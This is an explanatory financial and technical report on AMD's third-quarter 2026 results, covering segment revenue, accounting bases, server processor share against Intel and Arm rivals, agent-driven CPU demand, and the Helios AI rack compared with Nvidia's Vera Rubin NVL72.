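# AMD's third-quarter 2026 results and its $17 billion fourth-quarter forecast

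## The quarter in figures and how AMD reports it

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is an American company that designs computer chips. Its main products are central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run a computer's programs, and graphics processing units (GPUs), which suit video games and artificial intelligence because they do many calculations at once. On Tuesday, November 3, 2026, after US stock markets closed, AMD reported its results for the third quarter of its financial year. Revenue was a record $13.377 billion, 45% more than a year earlier. The same day, AMD forecast revenue of about $17 billion for the fourth quarter.

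Some reports from Asia are dated November 4 because it was already Wednesday there. *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), gives the Beijing date. The quarter ran for thirteen weeks, from June 28 to September 26, so it only roughly matches July to September. The year-earlier quarter, which ended on September 27, 2025, was also thirteen weeks long, so no extra week distorts the comparison.

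### What AMD sells

AMD designs its chips, and outside companies, including Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. (TSMC), make them. *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Lisa Su, AMD's chair and chief executive, visited TSMC and other suppliers in Taiwan in October and afterwards said that AMD would raise its supply substantially in the coming year. On the results call with analysts, Su said AMD has to secure wafers (the silicon discs on which factories make chips), substrates (the bases that hold chips and connect them to a circuit board), advanced packaging (the joining of several chips into one unit) and memory.

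Because of this arrangement, AMD's quarterly sales depend on what its suppliers can deliver as well as on what customers want. In its second-quarter release of August 4, AMD (2026) listed manufacturers' capacity and memory availability among the risks to its forecasts.

AMD reports its revenue in three segments. Data Center includes EPYC server processors and Instinct GPUs, which AMD sells as AI accelerators. It also includes networking chips and Helios, a system that fills a whole server rack with AMD's GPUs, processors and networking. Client and Gaming includes Ryzen processors for desktop and notebook PCs, Radeon graphics cards, and "semi-custom" chips, which AMD designs for one customer's product, such as a games console. Embedded includes chips for industrial machines, robots, test instruments and aircraft electronics. Much of what Embedded sells is programmable, meaning that the customer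 can reconfigure the chip's logic after it is manufactured.

AMD divides its segments more by market than by type of chip. It lists CPUs in all three segments and programmable chips in both Data Center and Embedded. "Processor sales" at AMD could therefore refer to any of three businesses with different buyers and prospects.

AMD's tables list Client and Gaming revenue separately, though the two form one segment, but give only a single figure for Data Center, by far the largest segment. Data Center's two main parts, server processors and the accelerator business that AMD calls Data Center AI, are growing for different reasons, but readers have to estimate each part's revenue from the growth rates that executives mention on the earnings call.

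### The terms AMD reports in

Almost every figure comes with two growth rates. The year-over-year rate compares the quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, and the sequential rate compares it with the previous quarter. The year-over-year rate is more reliable in a seasonal business such as PCs because it compares the same time of year, but the sequential rate shows a change of direction sooner. AMD's total revenue rose 45% year over year and 16% sequentially. Gaming revenue fell 40% year over year but only 1% sequentially, because nearly all of the decline had happened by the second quarter of 2026.

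Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, including what AMD pays its manufacturers. Blackwood (2026), in *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*, puts it at 54% for the third quarter. Research, marketing, administration and some costs of past acquisitions took about another 33% of revenue, leaving an operating margin of 21%, or $2.832 billion of operating income.

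These figures follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the standard US rules. AMD also publishes non-GAAP figures, which leave out items that its managers do not consider part of the core business. On that basis, third-quarter gross margin was 56%, operating margin was 29% and operating income was $3.923 billion. The two versions differ by more than $1 billion for the quarter.

AMD publishes a reconciliation that leads from one version to the other. For the second quarter of 2026 it started from GAAP operating income of $1.990 billion and added back four items:

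- $503 million of stock-based pay, the value of the shares it grants to employees;
- $544 million of amortization on acquisitions. When AMD buys a company, it records the technology and customer relationships it has bought as an asset, and then writes down the value of that asset a little each quarter;
- $40 million of other costs, mostly from acquisitions;
- $17 million for a legal matter.

The result was $3.094 billion. Leaving out amortization is fairly reasonable, since it takes no cash in the quarter and concerns a price AMD paid years ago. Leaving out stock pay is more doubtful, because AMD grants it every quarter and would presumably have to pay its engineers some other way without it.

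AMD's non-GAAP results can still include unusual items. In the second quarter of 2025, AMD took an $800 million charge, mainly on inventory, after the US government restricted exports of the MI308, an Instinct GPU. AMD kept the charge in its non-GAAP results, and its non-GAAP gross margin for the quarter dropped to 43%. AMD calculated that the margin would have been about 54% without the charge. Profit growth measured against that quarter therefore overstates the improvement in the business, including the 245% rise in non-GAAP operating income in the second quarter of 2026. The third quarter of 2025 had no such charge, so it is a better basis for comparison with the results of November 2026.

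Net income is operating income adjusted for interest, tax, and gains or losses on investments. Dividing it by the number of shares gives earnings per share. AMD reports the "diluted" figure, which counts both existing shares and those it may still have to issue. For the third quarter this was $1.46 under GAAP and $2.09 on the non-GAAP basis, where AMD applies a fixed tax rate of 13%. Analysts publish their earnings estimates for AMD on the non-GAAP basis, so $2.09 is the figure to compare with them.

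The three segments' profits do not add up to AMD's GAAP operating income either, because AMD puts stock pay, amortization and acquisition costs in a separate category, "All Other", which has no revenue. Segment profits are therefore calculated much like the non-GAAP figures.

### Revenue by segment

The table gives revenue in millions of dollars. The figures for the third quarter of 2025 come from AMD's November release (AMD, 2025), and those for the second quarter of 2026 come from its August release. The figures for the third quarter of 2026 are those AMD reported, as given by Blackwood and 凤凰网.

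| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Year over year | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center | 4,341 | 6,718 | 8,546 | +97% | +27% |
| Client | 2,750 | 3,062 | 2,949 | +7% | −4% |
| Gaming | 1,298 | 779 | 773 | −40% | −1% |
| *Client and Gaming together* | *4,048* | *3,841* | *3,722* | *−8%* | *−3%* |
| Embedded | 857 | 977 | 1,109 | +29% | +14% |
| Total | 9,246 | 11,536 | 13,377 | +45% | +16% |

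The year-over-year growth rates that the press reported in November 2026 match those calculated from AMD's original 2025 figures, so there is no sign of a restatement that would make the rates misleading. AMD's sale of ZT Systems' server-manufacturing arm between the two quarters does not affect the comparison either. AMD still owned the business in the third quarter of 2025, but had already put it up for sale and did not include its sales in reported revenue.

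Data Center revenue grew by $4.205 billion from a year earlier, slightly more than the $4.131 billion increase in AMD's total revenue. Revenue from the other businesses fell by a combined $74 million, as a $525 million decline in Gaming slightly outweighed gains of $252 million in Embedded and $199 million in Client.

Data Center's share of revenue rose from 47% to 64% in the same twelve months. Kovar (2026) reports in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that Su also gave these figures on the call. The share rose because Data Center grew while revenue from the rest of AMD stayed almost flat, at $4.905 billion a year ago and $4.831 billion now. AMD attributed the segment's growth to demand for EPYC processors and the launch of the MI450 Series, its newest family of Instinct GPUs.

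The concentration of growth in Data Center is recent. Total revenue rose from $9.246 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $10.3 billion in the fourth, which AMD (2026) reported in February as a record, and was nearly unchanged at $10.253 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It rose by $1.283 billion in the second quarter, with $943 million coming from Data Center and $340 million from the other businesses. In the third quarter it rose by $1.841 billion, of which Data Center contributed $1.828 billion. The other businesses added only $13 million combined, because declines in Client and Gaming nearly offset a $132 million gain in Embedded.

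AMD entered the fourth quarter with its Data Center segment growing quickly, a much smaller segment growing at a decent pace, and its PC and gaming business starting to decline. Unless PC or gaming sales recover, any large increase in revenue has to come mostly from Data Center.

### The result against AMD's guidance and analysts' estimates

AMD's guidance, its public forecast for the next quarter, gives a midpoint and a range around it. In its August 4 release, AMD forecast third-quarter revenue of about $13 billion, plus or minus $300 million, and a non-GAAP gross margin of about 56%. It did not forecast revenue for individual segments, but Jean Hu, the chief financial officer, said in the release that she expected Data Center sales to accelerate in the second half of the year.

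Revenue was $13.377 billion, which was $377 million, or about 3%, above the midpoint of AMD's forecast and $77 million above the top of the range. Revenue grew 45% from a year earlier, compared with the 41% implied by the midpoint. Gross margin was 56%, as forecast. In her statement, Su stressed "revenue exceeding the high end of our guidance".

AMD's guidance is probably easier to beat because the company issues it well into the quarter it is forecasting. By August 4 more than five of the thirteen weeks had passed, and AMD presumably knew a good part of its orders for the remainder. A company also has good reason to choose a number it expects to beat, because investors punish a miss. AMD had beaten its guidance before. In November 2025 it forecast $9.6 billion for that year's fourth quarter, plus or minus $300 million, and then reported $10.3 billion, about $400 million above the top of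 the range. That forecast left out any sales of the MI308 to China, so the two numbers may not cover quite the same products. AMD's guidance was somewhat cautious in both quarters, but two quarters are a thin record.

Analysts seem to allow for this. *AMD earnings* (Dina, 2026) puts their average estimate of third-quarter revenue, compiled by the data company LSEG, at $13.09 billion, which is $90 million above the midpoint of AMD's guidance. AMD beat the estimate by $287 million, or 2.2%, a smaller margin than its beat against the guidance. Profit exceeded expectations by more than revenue did, with non-GAAP earnings per share of $2.09, 7% above the $1.95 estimate that Wheatley reports.

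Different services poll different analysts, so their averages vary a little. 财经网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元* (2026), a short item from a Chinese financial news site, gives estimates of $13.08 billion for total revenue, $8.2 billion for Data Center revenue and $1.97 for earnings per share. On these figures, all of the revenue surprise came from Data Center, which beat its estimate by about $350 million, while total revenue beat its own by only about $300 million. By subtraction, analysts had expected some $4.88 billion from PCs, gaming and embedded chips together, and AMD delivered $4.83 billion. That shortfall is small enough that rounding in the $8.2 billion estimate could explain it.

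## Server processors

A server processor is the CPU of a data center computer that works for many users at once. AMD sells its EPYC server processors mainly to cloud providers, which rent out computing power or run large online services, and to enterprises, which are companies and other organizations that run their own servers. On the November 3 call, Su said that sales to each group had more than doubled from a year earlier. AMD had previously forecast server growth of more than 80%, Kovar reports.

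Enterprise sales also doubled, so the growth did not depend only on a few very large cloud companies. Su said that enterprise sell-through, meaning sales by server makers and distributors to end buyers, was a record, and that AMD had added dozens of first-time customers in financial services, communications, retail and healthcare. The sell-through record is evidence of demand from end buyers, whereas AMD's own sales could also rise if server makers were just building up inventory.

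By a rough estimate, EPYC revenue was at least $4.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, slightly over half of Data Center revenue. S&P Global (2026) puts AMD's data center GPU revenue at $2.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 209% from a year earlier. Subtracting GPUs from the segment's total leaves about $3.9 billion for that quarter and $2.3 billion for the second quarter of 2025. Most of the remainder is presumably EPYC, with some networking and programmable chips. AMD said on its November 2025 call that EPYC sales set a record in the third quarter of 2025, so the base for the latest comparison was probably about $2.3 billion or a little more. Doubling that base gives the estimate of at least $4.6 billion.

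On that estimate, the difference between 80% and 100% growth was about $460 million in revenue. AMD's total revenue exceeded the midpoint of its guidance by $377 million, so server processors alone could account for the entire excess. The comparison is rough because "more than 80%" was a minimum, and AMD may have built a higher figure into its guidance.

Server revenue also grew faster than accelerator revenue over the year. If server revenue more than doubled while the Data Center segment grew 97%, revenue from the rest of the segment, which is mostly accelerators, must have grown by less than 97%.

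### Why AI agents need CPUs

Su said AI agents were a big reason for the cloud demand. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to work through a task in many steps and can use tools such as a web browser, a database or a programming environment. Su called personal and enterprise agents "the next killer app for CPUs in the cloud".

The AI model itself usually runs on GPUs or other accelerators. Most of what happens between one call to the model and the next runs on CPUs. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a fault in an online shop's checkout page:

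1. The model processes the request on GPUs and produces a command, for instance to run the shop's automatic tests.
2. A control program on a CPU receives the command, checks that the agent has permission, and starts an isolated copy of the shop's software, where a mistake can do no harm.
3. The CPU runs the tests. This can take seconds or minutes, during which the GPUs can serve other users.
4. The control program sends the test results back to the model, which produces another command, perhaps a database query for recent failed orders. The database runs on CPUs as well.
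5. The cycle repeats until the tests pass or the agent gives up.

A simple chatbot needs much less CPU work, because the CPU only passes the user's question to the model and returns the answer. An agent might go through the cycle dozens of times for a single request, and its isolated environment takes up memory even while it waits for the model. A cloud provider that runs many thousands of agents at once therefore needs a lot of CPU capacity in addition to its GPUs.

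Wheatley writes that agents run much more efficiently on CPUs than on GPUs. This is true of the tests, queries and searches that agents run, but large models still need accelerators, and an agent calls its model more often than a chatbot does. Agents should therefore raise demand for both kinds of chip. CPU demand is growing strongly, but Peddie (2026), in *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined*, reports that the ratio of GPUs to CPUs rose in cloud inference (the running of trained models) even as data centers kept adding CPUs.

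It is hard to say how much of EPYC's growth comes from agents, because the same server can run an agent's tests and later an ordinary website, and a chip supplier has no simple way to tell the two uses apart. Su's account is plausible, and she talks to the buyers, but she also has an interest in linking AMD's older product line to AI.

### Processors that feed accelerators

AI also raises demand for CPUs because accelerators cannot run a server by themselves. Each accelerator server needs one or more host processors, a part of the system engineers often call the head node. The host runs the operating system, fetches data from storage or the network, converts it into a form the accelerators can use, and starts their calculations. It also handles errors and synchronizes the server with others working on the same job.

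A slow host CPU leaves accelerators waiting for data. Since accelerators usually cost far more than CPUs, buyers have good reason to pay extra for a fast host. AMD's *AAI 2026*, a press release from its Advancing AI event, promotes the speed and memory bandwidth (how fast a processor can move data to and from memory) of the company's newest processors as a way to keep accelerators "fully fed".

Kovar reports that AMD won major head-node deployments with several of the largest AI developers and cloud providers. Su gave the example of OpenAI, which chose Turin, the fifth EPYC generation, as the host for its first custom accelerator platforms. Those accelerators are an alternative to AMD's own Instinct GPUs, although OpenAI also buys AMD's Helios racks. AMD can therefore earn some revenue from an AI system even when the customer prefers a different accelerator. OpenAI's choice is better evidence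 of Turin's standing with a demanding customer than of third-quarter sales, because it does not establish how many processors OpenAI will buy or when.

Customers need more host processors as they install more accelerators, but CPU demand from agents depends more on how heavily people use AI. If cloud companies cut their spending on new AI data centers, AMD would lose host processor sales almost immediately, but existing accelerators could still support more agents and more CPU work.

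### Turin, Venice and Helion

Most of the third quarter's server growth must have come from processors already on the market, especially Turin. Su said that public cloud companies now use Turin more widely than any other EPYC generation, and that the largest of them offer over 540 Turin instance types. An instance type is a rentable virtual computer with a set amount of processing power and memory. The number shows that Turin is widely available, but it does not measure how many chips cloud providers have bought, because a provider can offer many instance types on the same model of server.

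AMD launched Venice, the sixth EPYC generation, at the Advancing AI event in July (AMD, 2026). In the third quarter, AMD began shipping the chips to paying customers rather than only as test samples. Su said that early demand was the strongest for any new EPYC generation. Server makers have committed to more than 240 Venice platforms, 20% more than for the older Turin. A platform is a server design, and server makers could commit to many designs before they know how many machines they will sell.

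Venice probably contributed little to third-quarter revenue because shipments had only just begun and the first servers from established brands were due in the fourth quarter. Cloud providers are also installing Venice in the fourth quarter but do not plan to rent it out until early 2027. AMD earns revenue when it sells the chips, so its fourth-quarter forecast can include those sales.

AMD also introduced Helion, a design for a server rack filled with CPUs and no GPUs. One rack holds up to 144 Venice processors with nearly 74,000 threads, or about 512 per processor. A thread is a sequence of instructions that a processor can run alongside others. The rack suits agents because their work often consists of many small, separate jobs. AMD says in its event release that Venice can run the most agents per watt, per dollar and per rack. The comparison is AMD's own, but power and space matter to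 data center operators, who often run short of one or the other before they run short of money.

Helion is a reference design, so server makers build and sell the rack using AMD's plans and chips. Kovar reports that every major server maker intends to offer one, with the first systems shipping in the fourth quarter. Helion is easily confused with Helios, AMD's rack for accelerators. Wheatley mentions "Helion racks" already running at Meta, but the surrounding passage is about GPUs, so Wheatley almost certainly means Helios.

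### Volume, market share and price

AMD's server revenue could double because customers buy more server processors from all suppliers, because AMD wins a larger share of those purchases, or because it earns more from each processor. Shipment data make it possible to estimate the size of each effect.

The best-known data come from Mercury Research, which tracks processor shipments. Its market-share figures cover x86 processors, the family that AMD and Intel make, which run the same software. Lilly (2026), in *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market*, puts AMD's share of x86 server units at 35.5% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 27.8% a year earlier (heise online, *Processors*). Total server units rose 20% over the same period, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025*.

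| Part of AMD's server growth | Change, Q3 2025 to Q3 2026 | Multiplies revenue by |
|---|---|---|
| x86 server processors sold by AMD and Intel | +20% | 1.20 |
| AMD's share of those units | 27.8% to 35.5% | 1.28 |
| AMD's revenue per processor (the remainder) | about +30% or more | 1.30 |
| AMD's server revenue | more than doubled | 2.00 or more |

Market growth and AMD's larger share together raised the number of processors it sold by about 53%, a little over half the increase needed to double its revenue. The rest must have come from higher revenue per processor, which on these figures was the largest of the three effects. If revenue grew by much more than 100%, the increase per processor was larger still.

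Peddie's separate count gives a similar result. It puts server shipments at 8.13 million units, up 23% from 6.59 million a year earlier, and AMD's share at 34.1%. Revenue per processor rose between 27% and 32%, depending on which of the two market shares is used with these totals.

Revenue per processor can rise because customers choose models with more cores (the units within a chip that carry out instructions) or because AMD charges more for the same model. Peddie reports a "higher-value product mix", which supports the first explanation, but also that demand continued to exceed supply, which usually allows sellers to raise prices or offer smaller discounts. Both probably played a part. Any price increase that depends on the shortage could disappear in later quarters if the shortage ends, but customers who need more cores will probably still need them.

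More than half of AMD's 7.7-point share gain over the year came in the first quarter of 2026. Mercury put the share at 28.8% in the fourth quarter of 2025. TweakTown's *AMD hits an all-time high x86 CPU market share record* reports 33.2% for the first quarter of 2026, and *AMD Hits Record x86 Market Share To Cut Into Intel's Chip Lead* (Lilly, 2026) reports 34.5% for the second, a gain of 1.3 points.

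This timing will affect AMD's growth rates. If its share stays at 35.5%, it will be 23% larger than a year earlier in the fourth quarter of 2026, but only 7% larger in the first quarter of 2027. To keep doubling its server revenue, AMD would then have to rely much more on market growth and revenue per processor.

Mercury also estimates that AMD's share of x86 server revenue rose from 39.5% in the third quarter of 2025, according to HotHardware's *AMD Surges To 36% Desktop CPU Share*, to 46.2% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue*. AMD's revenue share was much larger than its unit share in both quarters, and its average revenue per processor works out to about 1.7 times Intel's.

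Most of that gap seems to arise because Mercury's count of Intel server units includes cheaper processors for networking and storage equipment. Dean McCarron, Mercury's president, calculated that AMD would have had 46.4% of units in the second quarter of 2026 if the comparison covered only EPYC and Xeon SP, Intel's main server line. That is almost the same as AMD's recent share of revenue. The figures come from adjacent quarters and do not cover exactly the same products, but they suggest that AMD and Intel earn similar amounts from the chips that compete directly.

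### Intel and Arm-based rivals

Intel's server revenue also rose sharply, which suggests that AMD did not grow mainly by taking existing business from Intel. Intel's Data Center Group reported record growth of 59% for the second quarter of 2026 (Martin, 2026, *Intel's CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low*). Wheatley describes Intel's data center growth as strong in the third quarter too.

Intel sold only about 8% more server processors in the second quarter, because its share of the x86 server market fell by 7.3 percentage points to 65.5% while the market grew by nearly 20% in units. To account for Intel's revenue growth, its revenue per processor must have risen by roughly half, or slightly less, though this estimate is imprecise because the Data Center Group presumably has some revenue from other products. Even so, customers were paying more per server processor at both companies, so AMD's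 higher revenue per processor is unlikely to have been simply a result of Turin being a better chip.

Intel's server processor unit sales were about 7% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, based on Mercury's figures for market share and market growth. Based on those market shares and Peddie's totals, customers bought about 1.5 million more server processors than a year earlier, and AMD gained share by supplying roughly two-thirds of the increase.

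Some of that new business may have gone to AMD because Intel could not deliver chips in time. Wheatley reports that investors doubted Intel could meet demand, and that these doubts and weak guidance pushed its shares down by more than 30% in late October. Customers who bought EPYC instead might stay with AMD, since x86 software generally runs on either company's chips and switching is not very hard. But that would also make it easier for them to return to Intel.

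The results from both companies support AMD's claim that demand for server processors rose strongly, but they are weaker evidence that agents caused the rise. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, server CPU revenue had stagnated because cloud companies were concentrating their spending on GPUs and data center construction, and six months of soaring CPU demand followed. Some recent purchases could therefore be postponed replacements for old servers. Those orders would decline once buyers had caught up, whereas demand from agents would continue to grow with their use. Peddie, who does not sell processors, also connects the growth in units to agents, which gives AMD's explanation some independent support. Both causes could easily have contributed, and the shipment figures don't show how much of the growth came from each.

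The x86 figures also leave out a third group of competitors, the makers of Arm-based processors. Arm, a British company, licenses its processor designs and instruction set to other companies for use in their own chips. SemiAnalysis reports that the largest cloud companies have introduced Arm-based processors for their own data centers, which reduces the market open to x86 suppliers. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI accelerators, also has an Arm-based server processor, Vera, which can serve as the host processor, the role AMD wants for EPYC.

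TweakTown reports that Mercury found shipments of Arm server processors nearly doubled in the year to the first quarter of 2026. They grew faster than AMD's server processor shipments, which rose an estimated 53% in the year to the third quarter, although the periods differ. This is further evidence that demand rose across the whole market. Including Arm chips also brings AMD's share of all server processors below 35.5%. If Arm chips made up a fifth of the total, for example, AMD's share would be about 28%.

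Competition from Arm processors matters most for AMD's sales to cloud companies. These companies cannot easily move customers' x86 software to Arm, because programmers often have to rebuild and retest it. They can more easily move software they write themselves, including the control programs and isolated environments that AI agents use. If EPYC processors stay scarce or keep getting more expensive, cloud companies will have a stronger reason to run that software on their own Arm chips.

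## AI accelerators and the Helios rack

Sales of Instinct GPUs, the core of Data Center AI, set a record in the third quarter of 2026, according to Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese report on the November 3 call. AMD also began volume shipments of the MI455X, the main AI chip of its new MI450 Series. Kovar reports that lead customers Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle have brought their first Helios racks online.

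### What an Instinct GPU does

An AI model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training and stored in very large tables. To train or run the model, a computer repeatedly multiplies these tables by data. Most of these multiplications don't depend on each other, so a GPU can spread them over thousands of small arithmetic units. AMD builds Instinct GPUs for this work rather than for displaying graphics.

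The GPU also has to fetch the weights from memory. A model generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the GPU has to read a large share of the weights again for each token. Memory speed therefore often limits how fast the model can answer. Instinct GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor.

The MI455X has twelve of these stacks, with a capacity of 432 gigabytes (GB), according to StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*. It can move 23.3 terabytes (TB) per second, so it could read its entire memory in about 19 milliseconds. Its predecessor, the MI355X from the MI350 Series, would need 36 milliseconds to read its 288 GB. Peak computing speed has quadrupled to about 40 petaflops, or 40 million billion calculations per second. That figure applies to four-bit numbers, which are coarse but accurate enough for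 much of the work of running a trained model.

AMD's names for this generation overlap. In its second-quarter highlights, AMD (2026) listed the MI455X under the "MI400 Series", along with the MI430X, a chip for scientific computing. The MI430X will be used in Europe's LUMI-AI supercomputer, which is not due to start up until the second half of 2027.

### Why AMD moved from chips to racks

The largest models do not fit on one GPU. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 GB even at four bits per weight, and it needs more memory for each conversation it handles. Operators therefore split a model across several GPUs, which have to exchange intermediate results for every token. If the links are slow, the expensive GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data.

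Many recent models depend even more on these links. These models divide most of their weights into "experts" and use only a few experts for each token. An operator can spread the experts over dozens of GPUs, but each token's data then has to travel to the GPUs that hold its experts. StorageReview writes that for two generations, Nvidia's NVLink connections were the only way to get top performance from models spread out this way. The MI355X could exchange 1.08 TB per second with neighboring GPUs, less than a third of the MI455X's 3.6 TB per second.

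Faster links are practical only over short distances, so the GPUs have to sit close together. That much hardware in one place needs its own power supply and liquid cooling. AMD could not solve this with a better chip alone, and it now describes the rack, rather than the chip or the server, as the "fundamental unit of AI compute".

Racks also let AMD sell more to each customer. A full Helios rack contains 72 GPUs, 18 Venice server processors and more than 200 networking chips, all from AMD. Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse*, puts the price of a rack at $5 million to $5.5 million, or roughly $70,000 to $76,000 per GPU, including the rack's other components.

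AMD probably does not collect all of that money. Helios is a reference design, and according to AMD's product brochure, customers can build a rack from the plans, adapt the plans to their own data centers, or buy a finished system from one of AMD's partners. Those partners, which include HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro, need their own margin, and Broadcom supplies the switch chips. "Selling whole racks" therefore means selling most of the valuable chips in a rack, along with the design that makes them work together.

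The change has a cost for AMD too. A late switch or cooling part could now delay the installation of 72 GPUs at once.

### The parts of a Helios rack

The specifications below are those of AMD's reference design, and customers can change many of them.

Each rack has 18 compute trays, each with four MI455X GPUs and one Venice processor. The 72 GPUs have 31 TB of HBM in total, and any GPU can use the others' memory. The rack's peak speed is 2.9 exaflops with four-bit numbers and about half that with eight-bit numbers.

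The links inside the rack, called the scale-up network, use UALink, an open standard that lets one accelerator read and write another's memory directly. AMD runs UALink over ordinary Ethernet switch chips. Six switch trays hold two chips each, and every GPU connects to all twelve chips, so data passes through only one switch to reach any other GPU. If a switch chip fails, each GPU loses a twelfth of its bandwidth and the job continues. The links have a total bandwidth of 260 TB per second.

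A separate scale-out network connects the rack to other racks. Each GPU has three AMD network cards that each carry 800 gigabits per second, for a total of 2,400 gigabits per second. The cards attach directly to the GPU, so traffic between racks does not pass through the host processor.

The host CPU is a 96-core version of Venice that runs at up to 5 gigahertz. AMD chose fewer, faster cores to keep the GPUs busy. Customers who want more general-purpose capacity can install the 256-core version instead.

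According to StorageReview, the Helios rack draws 225 to 245 kilowatts and needs about 385 liters of coolant a minute. It is 1.2 meters wide, twice the width of Nvidia's. A data center designed for air-cooled servers would have to be modified before it could install one, so AMD's sales also depend on how quickly its customers can prepare their buildings.

### Helios and Nvidia's Vera Rubin

Nvidia's rack of the same generation is the Vera Rubin NVL72, which combines Rubin GPUs with Vera processors. The table uses StorageReview's figures. Nvidia's peak speed in the table is its published speed per GPU multiplied by 72.

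| | AMD Helios | Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 | 72 |
| Host processors | 18 | 36 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 31 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,700 TB/s | 1,580 TB/s |
| Peak four-bit speed | 2.9 exaflops | 2.5 exaflops |
| Bandwidth inside the rack | 260 TB/s | 260 TB/s |
| Bandwidth to other racks, per GPU | 2,400 Gb/s | 1,600 Gb/s |

AMD's lead in memory is the most useful of these differences and the easiest to verify. With 50% more memory, an operator can serve more users at once from the same rack or let each of them work with longer documents. The extra memory also leaves AMD more exposed to a shortage. A Helios rack needs 864 stacks of HBM, which Reuters' *AMD forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates as data-center growth accelerates* (2026) describes as expensive and scarce.

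The lead in peak speed is less certain because each company can publish a figure that puts it ahead. AMD and Nvidia use different four-bit formats, and Nvidia's adjusts the scale of its numbers more finely, which helps preserve accuracy. Burke (2026) points out in *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* that Nvidia also advertises 3.6 exaflops for its rack in a mode that skips some of the calculations.

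Nvidia's connection between host and GPU is clearly faster than AMD's. One Vera processor exchanges 1.8 TB per second with the two GPUs it serves, while each MI455X has a link of only 0.256 TB per second to its Venice processor. The difference matters most for jobs that constantly load data from storage, since on Helios that data must pass through the host.

In its launch statement for Helios, AMD (2026) claims up to 30% more tokens per dollar than the NVL72. According to the footnotes, this is an estimate for one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and relies on AMD's projection of hourly rental prices. AMD models a speed advantage of 10% to 15% per GPU, so about half of the claimed saving must come from the assumption that Helios will be cheaper to rent.

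No independent benchmark was available at launch to check these claims. Burke noted on July 24 that neither rack had public third-party production tests, and he did not expect customers to see the exact advantages AMD had modeled. (His employer, Futurum, discloses that it does business with many technology companies, including some it writes about.) In November, Su reported "very strong performance with the initial deployments", but this is AMD's own assessment.

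AMD has published some measurements of working chips, and they are lower than the peak figures. StorageReview reports that the MI455X reached about 20 petaflops in four-bit arithmetic, half its theoretical maximum, in a test whose dimensions suited the chip. Bandwidth was much closer to the maximum, at 20 of 23.3 TB per second for memory and 3.2 of 3.6 TB per second for links to other GPUs.

That last result partly answers a concern from June, when Shilov (2026) warned in *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* that the drawbacks of Ethernet could hold the rack back. The links can evidently carry nearly as much data as AMD promised, but they could still deliver each small message late. Only tests of complete racks on real models would settle the concern.

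### First racks and large deployments

AMD kept to its Helios schedule in the third quarter. The Straits Times reported in July that shipments would start in the coming months (*AMD says its newest AI server is in full production*, 2026), and AMD was shipping the MI455X in volume before the quarter ended on September 26.

What the first racks are doing is less clear. Su said on the call that customers were "running their latest models and workloads on Helios", and Blackwood gives the same five names. Reuters wrote on the same day that Meta was testing the initial systems. AMD's own statement of October 27, reported in *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running* (Dina, 2026), supports Reuters. AMD said that Meta had installed its first racks and was testing them, and that AMD expected a broader deployment "in the near future".

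These accounts are compatible because engineers usually test a new system by running real models on it, so a rack can run Meta's latest model before it serves any of Meta's users. Testing at Meta had been going on since at least July, when AMD described engineers from both companies working side by side on an early version of the platform. Su's statement doesn't show how far along the other four customers are, though Singal (2026), in *Helios marks AMD's biggest AI infrastructure push yet*, had already mentioned an early deployment at Microsoft in July.

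The customers' plans are far larger than a few racks:

- OpenAI agreed in 2025 to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs over several years. AMD said then that the first gigawatt would begin in the second half of 2026.
- Meta made its own 6-gigawatt agreement in February 2026. AMD (2026) expected shipments for the first gigawatt to begin in the second half of the year.
- Oracle planned to start with 50,000 GPUs, beginning in the third quarter of 2026. That would fill almost 700 racks.

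A gigawatt would power at most about 4,400 Helios racks, or some 320,000 GPUs, and fewer once cooling and other equipment are included. AMD cannot have shipped close to that many in the third quarter. If server processors brought in at least $4.6 billion, as estimated above, accelerators brought in no more than about $3.9 billion. Even if all of that had come from Helios at the reported price, it would have paid for fewer than 800 racks, which would use less than a fifth of a gigawatt. AMD's revenue per rack is probably lower than the full price, so the same money could represent more racks, but the true number must be much smaller because AMD was still selling older GPUs.

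The five customers are therefore just starting their deployments. Their racks show that Helios works well enough for demanding buyers to install it and run their models, but not yet that AMD and its partners can build thousands of racks on time, or that the racks will run reliably in such numbers.

Success with the standard MI455X does not remove all doubt about AMD's largest orders, because Meta's first gigawatt is to use a custom GPU based on the MI450 design. Some server makers had also barely started, which adds to the uncertainty. On December 2, EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking* still described HPE's shipments as planned for 2026, although HPE was among the first big server makers in line to ship.

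Product quality is part of the reason AMD has such an impressive list of customers, but not all of it. AMD has financial ties to some of them, including warrants, a $1 billion investment in Meta and, as Wheatley reports, a commitment to invest $5 billion in Anthropic. These companies also have their own reasons to want a supplier besides Nvidia, even one whose racks are only about as good.

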